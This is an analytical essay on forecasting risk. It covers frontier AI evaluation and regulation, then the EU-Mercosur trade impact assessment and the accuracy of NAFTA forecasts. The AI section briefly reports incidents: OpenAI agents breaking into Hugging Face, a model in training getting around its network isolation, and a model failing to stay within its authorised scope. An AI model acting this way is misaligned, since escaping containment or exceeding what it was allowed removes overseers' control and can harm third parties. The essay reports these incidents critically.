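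METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under tighter conditions. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model.

METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers have given it free access to their models. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its next evaluation still has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Ten days of outside access also reveal little about how a company uses a model internally, where the model may have fewer restrictions.

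Embedded assessments are meant to address the second problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pledged to do the same. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that these evaluators would have roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. On 21 September GovAI urged developers to begin at once. It recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

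Evaluators inside a company could examine evidence that no outside test provides. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that they analyse the developer's internal incidents, ask whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment, and consider whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm undetected. With access over many months, they could also compare what the developer expected of a model with what the model did.

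### What governments ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for dealing with catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law is meant to generate evidence for later policy.

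Much depends on details such as how specific the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. These reports give officials a record of harms that they can use to check how accurate the published assessments were. As of November 2026, SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

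The EU's AI Act also places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, separate from the postponed duties for high-risk systems. Model providers can commit to meeting theirs by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as OpenAI and most of its major rivals have done. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for the Code and SB 53, under which it brings in external evaluators and uses their findings in its launch decisions.

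OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. It applies alongside the company's older Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Whether OpenAI considers a model acceptable may therefore depend on which framework it uses.

US Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, is much narrower. It sets up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Developers can choose whether to take part. The government asks those that do to let it examine any model above a classified threshold for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

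The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the process can catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Secrecy is defensible here because a public list of dangerous cyber skills would help attackers, but it will also prevent outsiders from checking whether the government's assessments prove accurate.

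### When an assessment changes the decision

OpenAI decides separately whether to train each model further in isolated systems, whether to let employees use it, and whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It has also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

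Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

These thresholds have affected what OpenAI does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reports that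 only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

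OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is good evidence that a pre-release assessment can stop a launch, even at a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It also means that nobody can check the forecast. OpenAI's brief confirmation included no failure rate or standard to compare it with, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly.

Stopping during training also delays development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a model in training got around its network isolation.

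### The risks that get less attention

All these decisions depended on what a model might do in an attack or outside its instructions. Page counts in the Mythos 5.1 card give a rough idea of where the effort goes. Chemical and biological tests take up about 16 pages, cybersecurity 14 and alignment 49. The card also reports tests of how the model responds to users, with sections on suicide, disordered eating, political bias and elections. It has no section on employment, users' relationships with other people, or what the public knows and believes.

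Anthropic has some of the data needed to forecast which jobs will change, because it tested the model on office work, legal work and other professional tasks. It reports the results under capabilities, as evidence of what customers can do with the model.

Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, studies how such gaps arise. He compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. (He revised the paper from a draft he produced with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the evidence is dated documents that anyone can consult.) He finds that companies are more likely to keep a risk in their own frameworks if it is measurable, severe and auditable, and if managing it does not put them at a competitive disadvantage. He calls the risks that drop out "orphan risks".

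Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, treated it as seriously as cyberattacks and rated its risk on a scale from low to critical. The second version, in April 2025, removed it and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse, for which OpenAI had published no thresholds. In May 2026, the framework that OpenAI wrote for California and the EU covered much of the same risk under the name "harmful manipulation". The law had changed in the meantime, but Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown.

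### Severity, added risk and measurement

Under the Preparedness Framework it revised in 2025, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm is severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, and net new if people could not already cause it with existing tools.

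Developers have good reason to use these criteria. They should find out before release whether a model helps people make weapons, because a single misuse could be catastrophic and irreversible. Many slower harms leave time for a developer to change the model or for a government to act. Holding back one company's model would also do little to protect jobs if competitors released similar ones.

But diffuse harm can also count as severe. Suppose an assistant gives slightly poor financial advice that costs each of 800 million users $300 a year. The total is $240 billion, which is on the scale that OpenAI calls severe, though no single user has lost enough to complain. The harm would also meet the "net new" condition if no earlier tool could have advised so many people so cheaply. Two other requirements together exclude it: the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI must be able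 to measure it. The first requirement is reasonable only if somebody is watching for slow harm and can still correct it when it appears, which Collingridge doubted.

A more serious difficulty is that a developer cannot set a useful threshold for a risk it has no way to test. It is also unlikely to invest in a test for a risk it does not track, so a risk can remain both untracked and untested. Anthropic's work on manipulation suggests that regulation can partly break this cycle. The Mythos 5.1 card includes a test in which the model plans and runs a simulated influence campaign, and a version without safety training scored in the range of the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

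Those are fair reasons to distrust the score. Yet when the evidence on CB-1 was uncertain, Anthropic assumed that the model had crossed the threshold and applied the safeguards. The smaller scale of the worst case may justify treating manipulation differently. Even so, users have a model that Anthropic tested for the ability to manipulate people on a large scale, and Anthropic cannot rule that ability out.

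## How a trade sustainability impact assessment makes its forecast

Unlike an AI model, a trade agreement cannot be tested before it takes effect. Trade officials forecast its consequences with an economic model, then use the results to infer effects on workers, rights and the environment.

The European Commission's *Policy evaluation* describes four studies over the life of a trade deal. An impact assessment helps the Commission and EU governments decide whether to open negotiations. During the talks, independent consultants carry out a more detailed sustainability impact assessment (SIA), so they have to guess the terms of the agreement as well as its effects. Once negotiators have settled the tariffs, the Commission calculates the effects of the actual terms in an economic analysis of the negotiated outcome, which helps parliaments decide whether to approve the deal. An ex-post evaluation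 follows when the agreement has been in force long enough to produce evidence.

### The steps of an SIA

One example is the SIA of the EU's agreement with Mercosur, which here means Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. The Commission hired LSE Consulting, a consultancy owned by the London School of Economics, to carry it out. The draft final report is *Sustainability Impact Assessment in Support of the Association Agreement Negotiations* (2020).

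The consultants began with screening, or deciding which effects deserved detailed study. Together with the Commission, they chose ten sectors, including beef, dairy, vehicles and financial services. They projected both economies to 2032 without an agreement, as a baseline, and wrote two scenarios for what the negotiators might agree. They ran an economic model for each scenario and took the difference from the baseline as the agreement's effect. From these results they worked out the social, environmental and human rights effects, partly by calculation and partly by argument. During the assessment they also consulted businesses, unions and campaign groups through questionnaires, roundtables and workshops in São Paulo and Buenos Aires.

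An SIA ends with recommendations. LSE Consulting recommended phasing in the tariff cuts on vehicles and machinery, retraining workers, and taking measures against deforestation. The Commission replies in a position paper. It decides for itself which recommendations to accept, as Dauphin and Dupré (2022) point out in *The European Commission's Trade Sustainability Impact Assessments*, a critique from Greenpeace and the Veblen Institute, a French think tank.

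Moïsé and Rubínová (2021), in *Sustainability Impact Assessments of Free Trade Agreements*, a review for the OECD, observe that these studies generally concentrate on the most likely and most salient effects. Screening can therefore exclude a diffuse harm before anyone has measured it, because a small loss in every sector may not be salient in any of them.

### Inside the economic model

Most SIAs rely on an applied general equilibrium model, a numerical model of whole economies in which a change in one market affects all the others. The model starts from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the rest. The table below describes an invented country with two industries and a 10 per cent tariff on imported machinery. Each column shows how one group spends its money, in millions of euros.

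| | Farms | Machinery makers | Households | Foreign buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Home-made machinery | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Imported machinery, before tariff | 10 | 20 | 0 | – | 30 |
| Tariff | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | 3 |
| Wages | 40 | 30 | – | – | 70 |
| Profit and rent | 19 | 8 | – | – | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 100 | 30 | |

The table balances. Farms sell products worth 100 and pay out 100. Households receive 70 in wages, 27 in profit and rent, and the 3 that the government collects in tariffs, and they spend all of it. Exports of 30 pay for imports of 30.

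The modeller assumes that the table describes an equilibrium, in which prices have settled where supply equals demand in every market. Calibration means choosing the model's constants so that it reproduces the table exactly. One such constant is the 20 cents' worth of domestically made machinery that farms need for each euro of output. Calibration guarantees a perfect fit to the base year, so the fit is no evidence that the model forecasts well. The modeller also cannot work out from one year's figures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price, and has to take that from other research.

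The modeller forecasts an agreement's effect by removing the tariff and using a computer to find new prices at which every market clears. Imported machinery becomes cheaper, so farms and factories buy more of it. Domestic machinery makers lose sales and need fewer workers. If trade has to balance, exports must grow to pay for the extra imports, so farms expand and hire the displaced workers. Households lose the tariff revenue but gain from cheaper goods. The forecast is the difference between the old equilibrium and the new one.

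LSE Consulting used a dynamic version of the GTAP model, named after the Global Trade Analysis Project, which maintains its database. The consultants grouped the database's 57 sectors and 140 regions into 31 sectors and 16 regions, and used 2011 as the base year.

### How the model turns a tariff cut into imports

Most such models assume that buyers see home and foreign versions of a product as similar but not identical, an idea the economist Paul Armington introduced in 1969. The ratio of imports M to home goods D is then:

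M / D = k × (P_D / P_M)^σ

P_D and P_M are the prices that buyers pay for home and imported goods. The exponent σ is the Armington elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers switch between the two when their relative price changes. The modeller sets the constant k so that the formula reproduces the base year's purchases.

Suppose producers charge 1 for either kind of machinery and do not change their prices. Buyers pay 1.1 for an imported machine with the 10 per cent tariff and 1 without it. Removing the tariff therefore raises the price ratio P_D / P_M from 1/1.1 to 1, and imports rise relative to home goods by a factor of 1.1^σ. This is an increase of 21 per cent if the elasticity σ is 2, and 61 per cent if it is 5. Farms in the table bought 50 imported machines for every 100 home-made ones, and would now buy 60.5 or 80.5 for every 100, respectively. In the full model producers' prices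 change too, which usually weakens the response, but the choice of elasticity still matters a great deal.

The formula cannot forecast new purchases where there were none in the base year. Households in the table buy no imported machinery, so calibration sets their k to zero, and the model forecasts that they will never buy any, however far its price falls. Likewise, a product that one country does not sell to another in the base year stays untraded in every scenario. Products with very little trade have nearly the same problem, because the model multiplies a small number, and its elasticities do not represent a firm's decision to modernise so that it can start exporting. In the more ambitious EU-Mercosur scenario, Mercosur's dairy exports to the EU grow by 165 per cent, but LSE Consulting cautions that they start from a low base and that further growth depends on more exporters meeting European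 standards of hygiene and quality.

### The forecast for the EU and Mercosur

The baseline itself includes forecasts of growth, population and the labour force, which the Commission's trade department supplied. The consultants added agreements that the EU had signed since 2011, such as the one with Canada, and corrected the tariffs on beef and sugar. The model still treats the United Kingdom as part of the EU. The table gives the main assumptions of the two scenarios and then some of the results for 2032.

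| | Conservative | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Mercosur industrial goods freed of tariffs | 90% | 100% |
| Mercosur farm goods freed of tariffs | 80% | 100% |
| EU industrial goods freed of tariffs | 100% | 100% |
| Cut in EU tariffs on meat, rice and sugar | 15% | 30% |
| Cut in EU tariffs on cereals and dairy | 15% | 100% |
| *Result:* EU GDP | +€10.9bn | +€15bn |
| *Result:* Mercosur GDP | +€7.4bn | +€11.4bn |
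| *Result:* EU beef imports from Mercosur | +30% | +64% |
| *Result:* EU beef output | −0.7% | −1.2% |

*Étude d'Impact sur la Durabilité à l'Appui des Négociations de l'Accord d'Association* (Mendez-Parra, Garnizova and colleagues, 2020), the French summary of the final report, gives the same headline figures.

The gain to the EU is 0.06 or 0.08 per cent of GDP, which the summary rounds to 0.1 in both cases. This is a difference in the level of GDP in 2032, not an increase in annual growth. In the conservative scenario, it comes to about €21 for each of the EU's roughly 510 million people. The effects on particular industries are larger. EU vehicle exports to Mercosur nearly double, and vehicle output falls by 1.7 per cent in Brazil and 2.8 per cent in Argentina.

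In this forecast, all the Argentine car workers who lose their jobs find others, because the model assumes full employment, with wages adjusting until everyone who wants work has it. LSE Consulting reports that growth in farming and food production offsets the job losses in Mercosur's factories, but the assumption guarantees that new jobs will replace the lost ones somewhere. The results would not show a mechanic who spends two years out of work before taking a worse job. At a discussion among practitioners in December 2021, Rashmi Banga of the UN trade body UNCTAD said that many of these models assume that workers and capital move freely between sectors, and that they often leave out short-term adjustment costs. The Centre for Development and Environment's *Quantity and Quality* summarises the discussion.

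### From output to wages and emissions

The social forecast is based on the wages and prices that the model predicts. In Argentina, real wages rise by 0.3 per cent for unskilled workers and 0.2 per cent for skilled ones in the conservative scenario, and consumer prices fall. LSE Consulting takes the rise in unskilled wages as a sign that poverty will fall slightly. But in Brazil, which has about four-fifths of Mercosur's people, the model predicts no change in real wages for either group.

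The consultants estimate emissions by multiplying each sector's output by its emissions per euro. Suppose that in the invented country farms emit 2 kilograms of greenhouse gas per euro of output and machinery makers emit 0.5. At the start, the country emits 240,000 tonnes. If the agreement raises farm output from €100 million to €102 million and lowers machinery output from €80 million to €78 million, emissions rise to 243,000 tonnes, although total output is the same. Economists call this a composition effect. A scale effect comes from producing more of everything, and a technology effect comes from a change in emissions per euro of output. The Mercosur calculation leaves out future improvements in technology.

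In Brazil the composition effect comes from farming. Under the conservative scenario, carbon dioxide emissions rise by 0.16 per cent, methane by 0.93 per cent and nitrous oxide by 1.54 per cent. LSE Consulting finds almost no change in total world emissions, because production moves from one place to another. The percentages imply that Mercosur emits about 12 million tonnes more a year and the EU about 1 million less, while the rest of the world emits 0.01 per cent less, or about 8 million tonnes. The near-zero total depends on this tiny percentage change in a very large quantity. If emissions outside the two blocs actually fell by 0.005 per cent, the reduction there would be half as large.

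### Causal chain analysis and the forests

For effects that do not fit into the model, assessors use causal chain analysis. They set out each step between a term of the agreement and an outcome, and look for evidence on each. Moïsé and Rubínová consider qualitative methods like this suitable for complicated links, such as those with biodiversity or regulation, but warn that bias and interest groups can influence them.

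LSE Consulting's forecast for deforestation starts with lower EU tariffs, which raise demand for Mercosur's beef. Ranchers can respond by keeping more cattle on existing pasture or by clearing forest. LSE Consulting cites evidence that most deforested land in Brazil carries less than one cow per hectare, leaving plenty of room for more. Between 2004 and 2012 Brazil produced more meat while deforestation fell sharply, and studies credit stricter enforcement and traders' promises not to buy from newly cleared land. The consultants conclude that deforestation will depend less on the agreement than on whether governments keep and enforce such rules.

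This analysis includes law enforcement, an important factor that the model lacks. It also shows how a favourable forecast could fail, because deforestation in Brazil had been rising again since 2012. But it does not estimate how many hectares ranchers would clear if enforcement stayed weak, so the forecast's accuracy would be hard to judge.

The report's summary nevertheless says that "according to the modelling results" no significant expansion of the agricultural frontier is likely. The model cannot support that claim directly, because it holds the supply of land fixed, so rising demand for pasture raises rents but adds no new pasture. The model shows only that the increase in farm output is small. *Dynamic Amazonia* (2020) forecasts that the agreement will increase deforestation. It combines a general equilibrium model of land-use change with a statistical model of where in the Brazilian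 Amazon clearing would occur.

A causal chain can also leave the direction of an effect uncertain. Firms that face new foreign competition may subcontract work to unregistered workshops, or lay off people who then take informal jobs. LSE Consulting reviews research on whether this happens and finds conflicting results, even for Brazil alone. Lost pension contributions are a plausible delayed harm, since a worker who moves into an informal job may not feel the loss until decades later. Assessors can identify this possibility in an SIA, but neither the model nor the causal chain gives them a numerical estimate of it.

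### Rules, averages and missing emissions

Many barriers to trade are rules, such as safety standards, rather than tariffs. To put a rule into the model, economists estimate the tariff that would reduce trade by the same amount. If a rule is equivalent to a 20 per cent tariff and an agreement removes a tenth of its effect, the equivalent falls to 18 per cent. At an elasticity of 5, imports rise by 8.8 per cent relative to home goods. If the rule was really equivalent to only a 5 per cent tariff, they rise by 2.4 per cent.

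Moïsé and Rubínová find these barriers much harder to quantify than tariffs, and Dauphin and Dupré call the estimates unreliable. LSE Consulting partly agrees. It assumed that the agreement would remove 5 or 10 per cent of the effect of Mercosur's barriers outside farming, but left farm barriers out of the model because the available estimates greatly exaggerated those in the EU. Leaving them out was better than using figures the consultants did not believe, but it means that the headline GDP figures exclude any effect of changes in food rules, which are among the changes that most worry European consumers. A rule enters such a model only as a cost, so removing it appears to be a gain even if it prevented illness.

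Dauphin and Dupré also object that the model's broad categories hide who gains and who loses, whether by country, sector or income. One category covers beef and sheep meat, and another covers all vehicles and transport equipment. If the whole 0.7 per cent fall in EU beef output hit regions that produce a tenth of the beef, those regions' output would fall by 7 per cent. Banga gave a similar example from a study of an agreement between Mercosur and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Its "leather products" category included both car seats and parts of shoes that use little leather, so an average emissions figure could mislead. For farming, Van Doorslaer and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre had already addressed the problem by pairing a model of the whole economy with a detailed farm model that shows where in the EU production changes.

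Dauphin and Dupré also criticise SIAs for leaving out climate emissions from international transport and from changes in land use. Leaving out land use is a serious omission for an agreement that affects beef from Brazil. They add that assessors infer small environmental effects from small economic ones, and that SIAs ignore cumulative effects. Farmers, or others on their behalf, raised cumulative effects in the Mercosur consultation, and LSE Consulting answered that these were beyond the scope of its study. Yet ten agreements that each cut beef output by 0.7 per cent would together cut it by almost 7 per cent, and assessing each agreement separately would be likely to miss that combined harm.

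Their broadest charge is that the modelling is tautological, because it assumes that freer trade is good and so must favour it. This goes too far, since LSE Consulting's conservative scenario forecasts a small loss of welfare for Uruguay, where the government loses more in tariff revenue than people gain in other ways. Still, a model that assumes full employment and leaves out the benefits of regulation is much more likely to forecast an overall gain.

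The practitioners who met in 2021, some months before the critique appeared, had answers to some of its criticisms. Joseph Francois of the World Trade Institute in Bern, who worked on the EFTA study, had combined a general equilibrium model with a method that follows emissions along supply chains. If Switzerland imports more from one country, which buys its raw materials from another, the method counts the emissions in both countries. Francois said that 90 per cent of an economic model's value lies in the information that goes into it, and that consultation can reveal interests economists had overlooked.

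Marzia Fontana, of the Institute of Development Studies, defended the models as a way to compare policy options, but wanted people from other disciplines to help decide how the models are structured. Caroline Dommen, an independent researcher, argued for starting with the most vulnerable people instead of the largest sectors. That would help more with harms that are large for a small group than with a harm spread thinly over everyone.

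### A forecast that arrived after the decision

The European Commission's *Publication of second edition of the handbook for Trade Sustainability Impact Assessment* (2016) says that sustainability impact assessments (SIAs) take place during trade negotiations so that they can inform the negotiators' work. The Commission issued the terms of reference for the second EU-Mercosur SIA in March 2017, according to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2019). The negotiators reached political agreement on 28 June 2019, before the draft interim report came out in October 2019 and the draft final report in July 2020. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final report of sustainability impact assessment for agreement* dates the final version to 29 March 2021, 21 months after the political agreement.

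The Ombudsman's finding of maladministration had come earlier that month. EU Reporter's *Ombudsman sustainability assessment should have been completed before EU Mercosur trade deal* (2021) adds that this was the only agreement since SIAs were introduced whose negotiations ended before a final report appeared. In its defence, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had commissioned two SIAs in 20 years of talks, and that consultants had completed the first in 2009. This only partly answers the criticism, because the first SIA modelled complete free trade, with no exceptions for sensitive farm products, and the Commission had ordered the second partly to bring in newer data.

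Dauphin and Dupré report that the European Court of Auditors had already criticised incomplete and late SIAs in 2014, and that final reports tend to appear two to four years after talks begin. The Mercosur draft of July 2020 still modelled two hypothetical agreements and advised the EU to consider quotas for sensitive farm products, a year after the negotiations had ended. *Comments on the draft final report* (2020), by ClientEarth, Conservation International, Fern and the Veblen Institute, asked the consultants to take account of this in their recommendations.

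Francois said at the 2021 discussion that a later assessment is more accurate, because the assessors know more about the terms, but less useful once the outcome is fixed. He recommended doing an assessment before negotiations start, to help frame them, and looking again at the likely effects when the content of the agreement is clearer.

The European Commission has since modelled the terms that negotiators agreed. Its *Economic analysis of the negotiated outcome* forecasts that by 2040 the agreement will raise GDP by 0.05 per cent in the EU and 0.25 per cent in Mercosur, and global carbon dioxide emissions by 0.0006 per cent. The Commission regards its economic figures as a lower bound, because they leave out benefits such as greater legal certainty for investors. The SIA's estimates for the EU, 0.06 and 0.08 per cent, are close to the Commission's 0.05 per cent, but both studies are forecasts,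 so neither can confirm the other.

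## Trade forecasts compared with what happened

Checking a trade forecast can take more than a decade, because an agreement can take that long to have its full effect. The most closely checked case is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico, which took effect in 1994. Policymakers relied mainly on general equilibrium models to forecast its consequences. By 2005 the three countries had cut the average tariff between them almost to zero.

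### The forecasts for NAFTA

In 2005 the economist Timothy Kehoe compared what three of these models had forecast with the trade that followed, and found that many of the forecasts were far off. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) reports that later evaluations reached the same conclusion, and that forecasts for particular industries were often negatively correlated with the outcomes. In those cases, trade tended to grow least in the industries where the model had forecast the most growth.

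One of the three was the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model, named after its creators. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), of the US International Trade Commission, compared its forecasts with the data in a preliminary draft, *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*. They also ran two newer models on data from around 1990 to see how well economists could have done. One was GTAP, the model behind the EU-Mercosur forecast. The other, based on work by the economists Eaton and Kortum, allows productivity to differ among producers within an industry, so some goods start being traded across borders when trade costs fall.

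The table shows the percentage change in each country's total trade, relative to its GDP. In the last row, a multiplicative error of 1 means a perfect forecast.

| | Actual, 1989–2008 | Brown-Deardorff-Stern (before NAFTA) | GTAP (in hindsight) | Eaton-Kortum (in hindsight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 66.7 | 4.3 | 23.6 | 45.4 |
| Canadian imports | 58.2 | 4.2 | 16.9 | 37.1 |
| Mexican exports | 120.3 | 50.8 | 79.4 | 130.4 |
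| Mexican imports | 64.2 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 58.3 |
| US exports | 39.2 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 24.0 |
| US imports | 46.2 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Median multiplicative error | – | 13.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The forecast made before NAFTA was too low by a factor of about two for Mexico and by factors of 13 to 20 for Canada and the United States. Its correlation with the six outcomes is still 0.86, because it correctly ranked Mexico's exports first. Correlation does not depend on the forecasts' overall scale, so dividing every forecast by ten would also give 0.86.

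Some of the shortfall arises because the model forecast only the effect of removing barriers within North America, while the actual figures include everything else that changed trade over 19 years, such as any worldwide fall in shipping costs. Fox and colleagues therefore also look at each country's share of its partners' imports. For example, anything that raises US imports from every country in the same proportion leaves Mexico's share unchanged.

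Mexico's share of US textile imports rose by 292 per cent. The old model had forecast a rise of 15 per cent, while GTAP gives 176 and the Eaton-Kortum model 338. For chemicals, the old model forecast that Mexico's share would fall by 6 per cent, but it rose by 46 per cent. Across 32 such flows in eight industries, the correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.31 for the old model, 0.86 for GTAP and 0.95 for the Eaton-Kortum model.

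The GTAP model's results depend heavily on the Armington elasticities, which set how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If they are all set to 3, the model forecasts a 70 per cent rise in Mexico's share of US textile imports. If they are all set to 8, it forecasts a 292 per cent rise, which is exactly what happened. But at 8 it also forecasts a 190 per cent rise in Canada's share, about twice the actual rise of 94 per cent. A modeller who tuned the elasticity to fit one trade flow would have made the forecasts for others less accurate.

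The newer models did well, but Fox and colleagues knew the outcome when they ran them, and Shikher had developed the version of the Eaton-Kortum model that did best. Fox and colleagues also had no pre-NAFTA figures for barriers other than tariffs, so they used estimates from 1999 to 2001, which means nobody could have made quite these forecasts in 1992. The exercise suggests that better forecasts were possible, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

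General equilibrium models have done better elsewhere. Kehoe and colleagues mention one that forecast the effects of a tax reform in Spain well overall.

### Products that hardly anyone traded

Kehoe and colleagues tested whether trade modelling had improved since the NAFTA forecasts of the early 1990s, using four agreements that took effect between 2004 and 2008. They fitted the standard GTAP model to 2004 data, set tariffs between each agreement's two partners to zero and recorded the predicted growth in each industry's exports. They compared this with actual growth from 2002 to 2015, relative to the exporting country's GDP, and gave more weight to industries with more trade.

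They then made a rival forecast from one fact about each industry, the share of its exports made up of little-traded products. To identify these products, they listed all the products that one country sold to the other, starting with the least traded, and stopped when the list accounted for 10 per cent of total trade. They predicted that industries with a larger share of these products would grow faster. The last two columns of the table give each method's correlation with actual growth.

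| Exports | Average tariff in 2002 | GTAP | Little-traded products |
|---|---|---|---|
| US to Australia | 4.5% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to US | 3.9% | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| US to Chile | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to US | 2.8% | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China to Chile | 7.0% | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile to China | 11.7% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China to New Zealand | 4.1% | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | 11.7% | −0.09 | 0.48 |
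| Average | 6.6% | 0.00 | 0.49 |

On average, GTAP's forecasts did not predict which industries would grow most, and the simple rule did better in all eight cases. GTAP did no better on the two trade flows where tariffs were highest, which suggests that its poor results were not due to tariffs being too low for their removal to matter.

The rule works because trade in little-traded products grows much faster than trade in other products. Between 1992 and 2006, Mexico's exports of little-traded products to Canada grew by 206 per cent more than GDP, and its other exports to Canada grew by 56 per cent more. At those rates, an industry's exports would grow by 116 per cent more than GDP (0.4 × 206 + 0.6 × 56) if little-traded products made up 40 per cent of them, and by 64 per cent more if the share were 5 per cent. Trade in these products may grow faster because winning customers abroad is costly,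 so exporters start small and expand over several years, a process that a standard model does not represent.

The rule has a serious limit as a forecast of impact. Its ranking of industries does not depend on the tariff cut, so it would be the same for a sweeping agreement and a trivial one. Trade in little-traded products also grows quickly during economic booms unrelated to a trade agreement. The rule therefore indicates where trade is likely to grow, but not how much of the growth the agreement will cause. Kehoe and his co-authors have combined it with tariff cuts and an estimated elasticity to forecast amounts, and report that this also beat the original NAFTA forecasts. The rule could be useful at the screening stage, when assessors choose which sectors to study in detail, because an industry with very little trade is easy to leave out even though it may change the most.

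Events unrelated to a trade agreement can outweigh its effects in a single industry. Petroleum rose from 1.9 per cent of US exports to Chile in 2002 to 33.6 per cent in 2015, mainly because of hydraulic fracturing. The value of Australian beef exports to the United States grew largely because beef prices rose, partly as a result of mad cow disease. Kehoe and colleagues left both out of their calculations. These exclusions are sensible, but an evaluator who chooses what to exclude after seeing the outcome has some freedom to make a model look more or less accurate.

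### Why the two evaluations disagree

Fox and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 for GTAP on NAFTA, while Kehoe and colleagues found a correlation of zero for it on the later agreements. The two studies used different tests as well as different agreements. Kehoe and colleagues also tested a model by the economists Caliendo and Parro on NAFTA. That model also builds on Eaton and Kortum, but its average correlation was −0.01, compared with 0.33 for the rule about little-traded products.

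Much of that poor average comes from trade between Canada and Mexico, where the model's correlations were −0.46 and −0.68. Without those two flows, its average is 0.27, slightly better than the simple rule's 0.24. Fox and colleagues left Canada-Mexico trade out of their overall correlation, on the grounds that it makes up about 1 per cent of NAFTA trade and that small flows are hard to measure. All their models forecast this trade badly. For instance, Mexico's wood exports to Canada were worth $8.2 million in 1989. Mexico's share of Canadian wood imports then rose by about 1,580 per cent, while the three models had forecast rises of between 14 and 23 per cent.

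Fox and colleagues also used eight broad industries where Kehoe and colleagues used 20 or more, and calculated a single correlation across all country pairs. Correctly forecasting that Mexico's share of US imports will grow more than the US share of Mexico's raises a model's score on such a test, even if the model ranks industries poorly within each country's imports. The two results are therefore compatible. A good model can forecast changes in large, established flows between broad industries, but its forecasts become unreliable as the industries get narrower and the starting trade gets smaller.

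Kehoe and colleagues compared versions of the Caliendo-Parro model with and without the input-output table that links industries. Removing the table barely changed the accuracy of the trade forecasts, and on average they improved slightly. Yet the links between industries are the main reason for using this kind of model, rather than a simpler one, to trace effects through an economy. The links presumably matter for output and jobs, but the NAFTA data provide no evidence that modellers have represented them correctly.

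### From trade to the headline gain

Politicians seldom quote forecasts for single industries such as textiles; they quote the forecast gain to the whole economy, which is harder to check. Fox and colleagues did not focus on GDP or prices because too many other events had affected both. They do report that studies made after NAFTA generally find small effects on employment, prices and welfare, as earlier forecasts had predicted. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because a small effect is hard to distinguish from none in economies of that size.

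Errors in forecasting trade may also carry over into the gain. In a wide class of recent trade models, the change in a country's welfare depends on only two numbers:

ŵ = λ̂^(1/ε)

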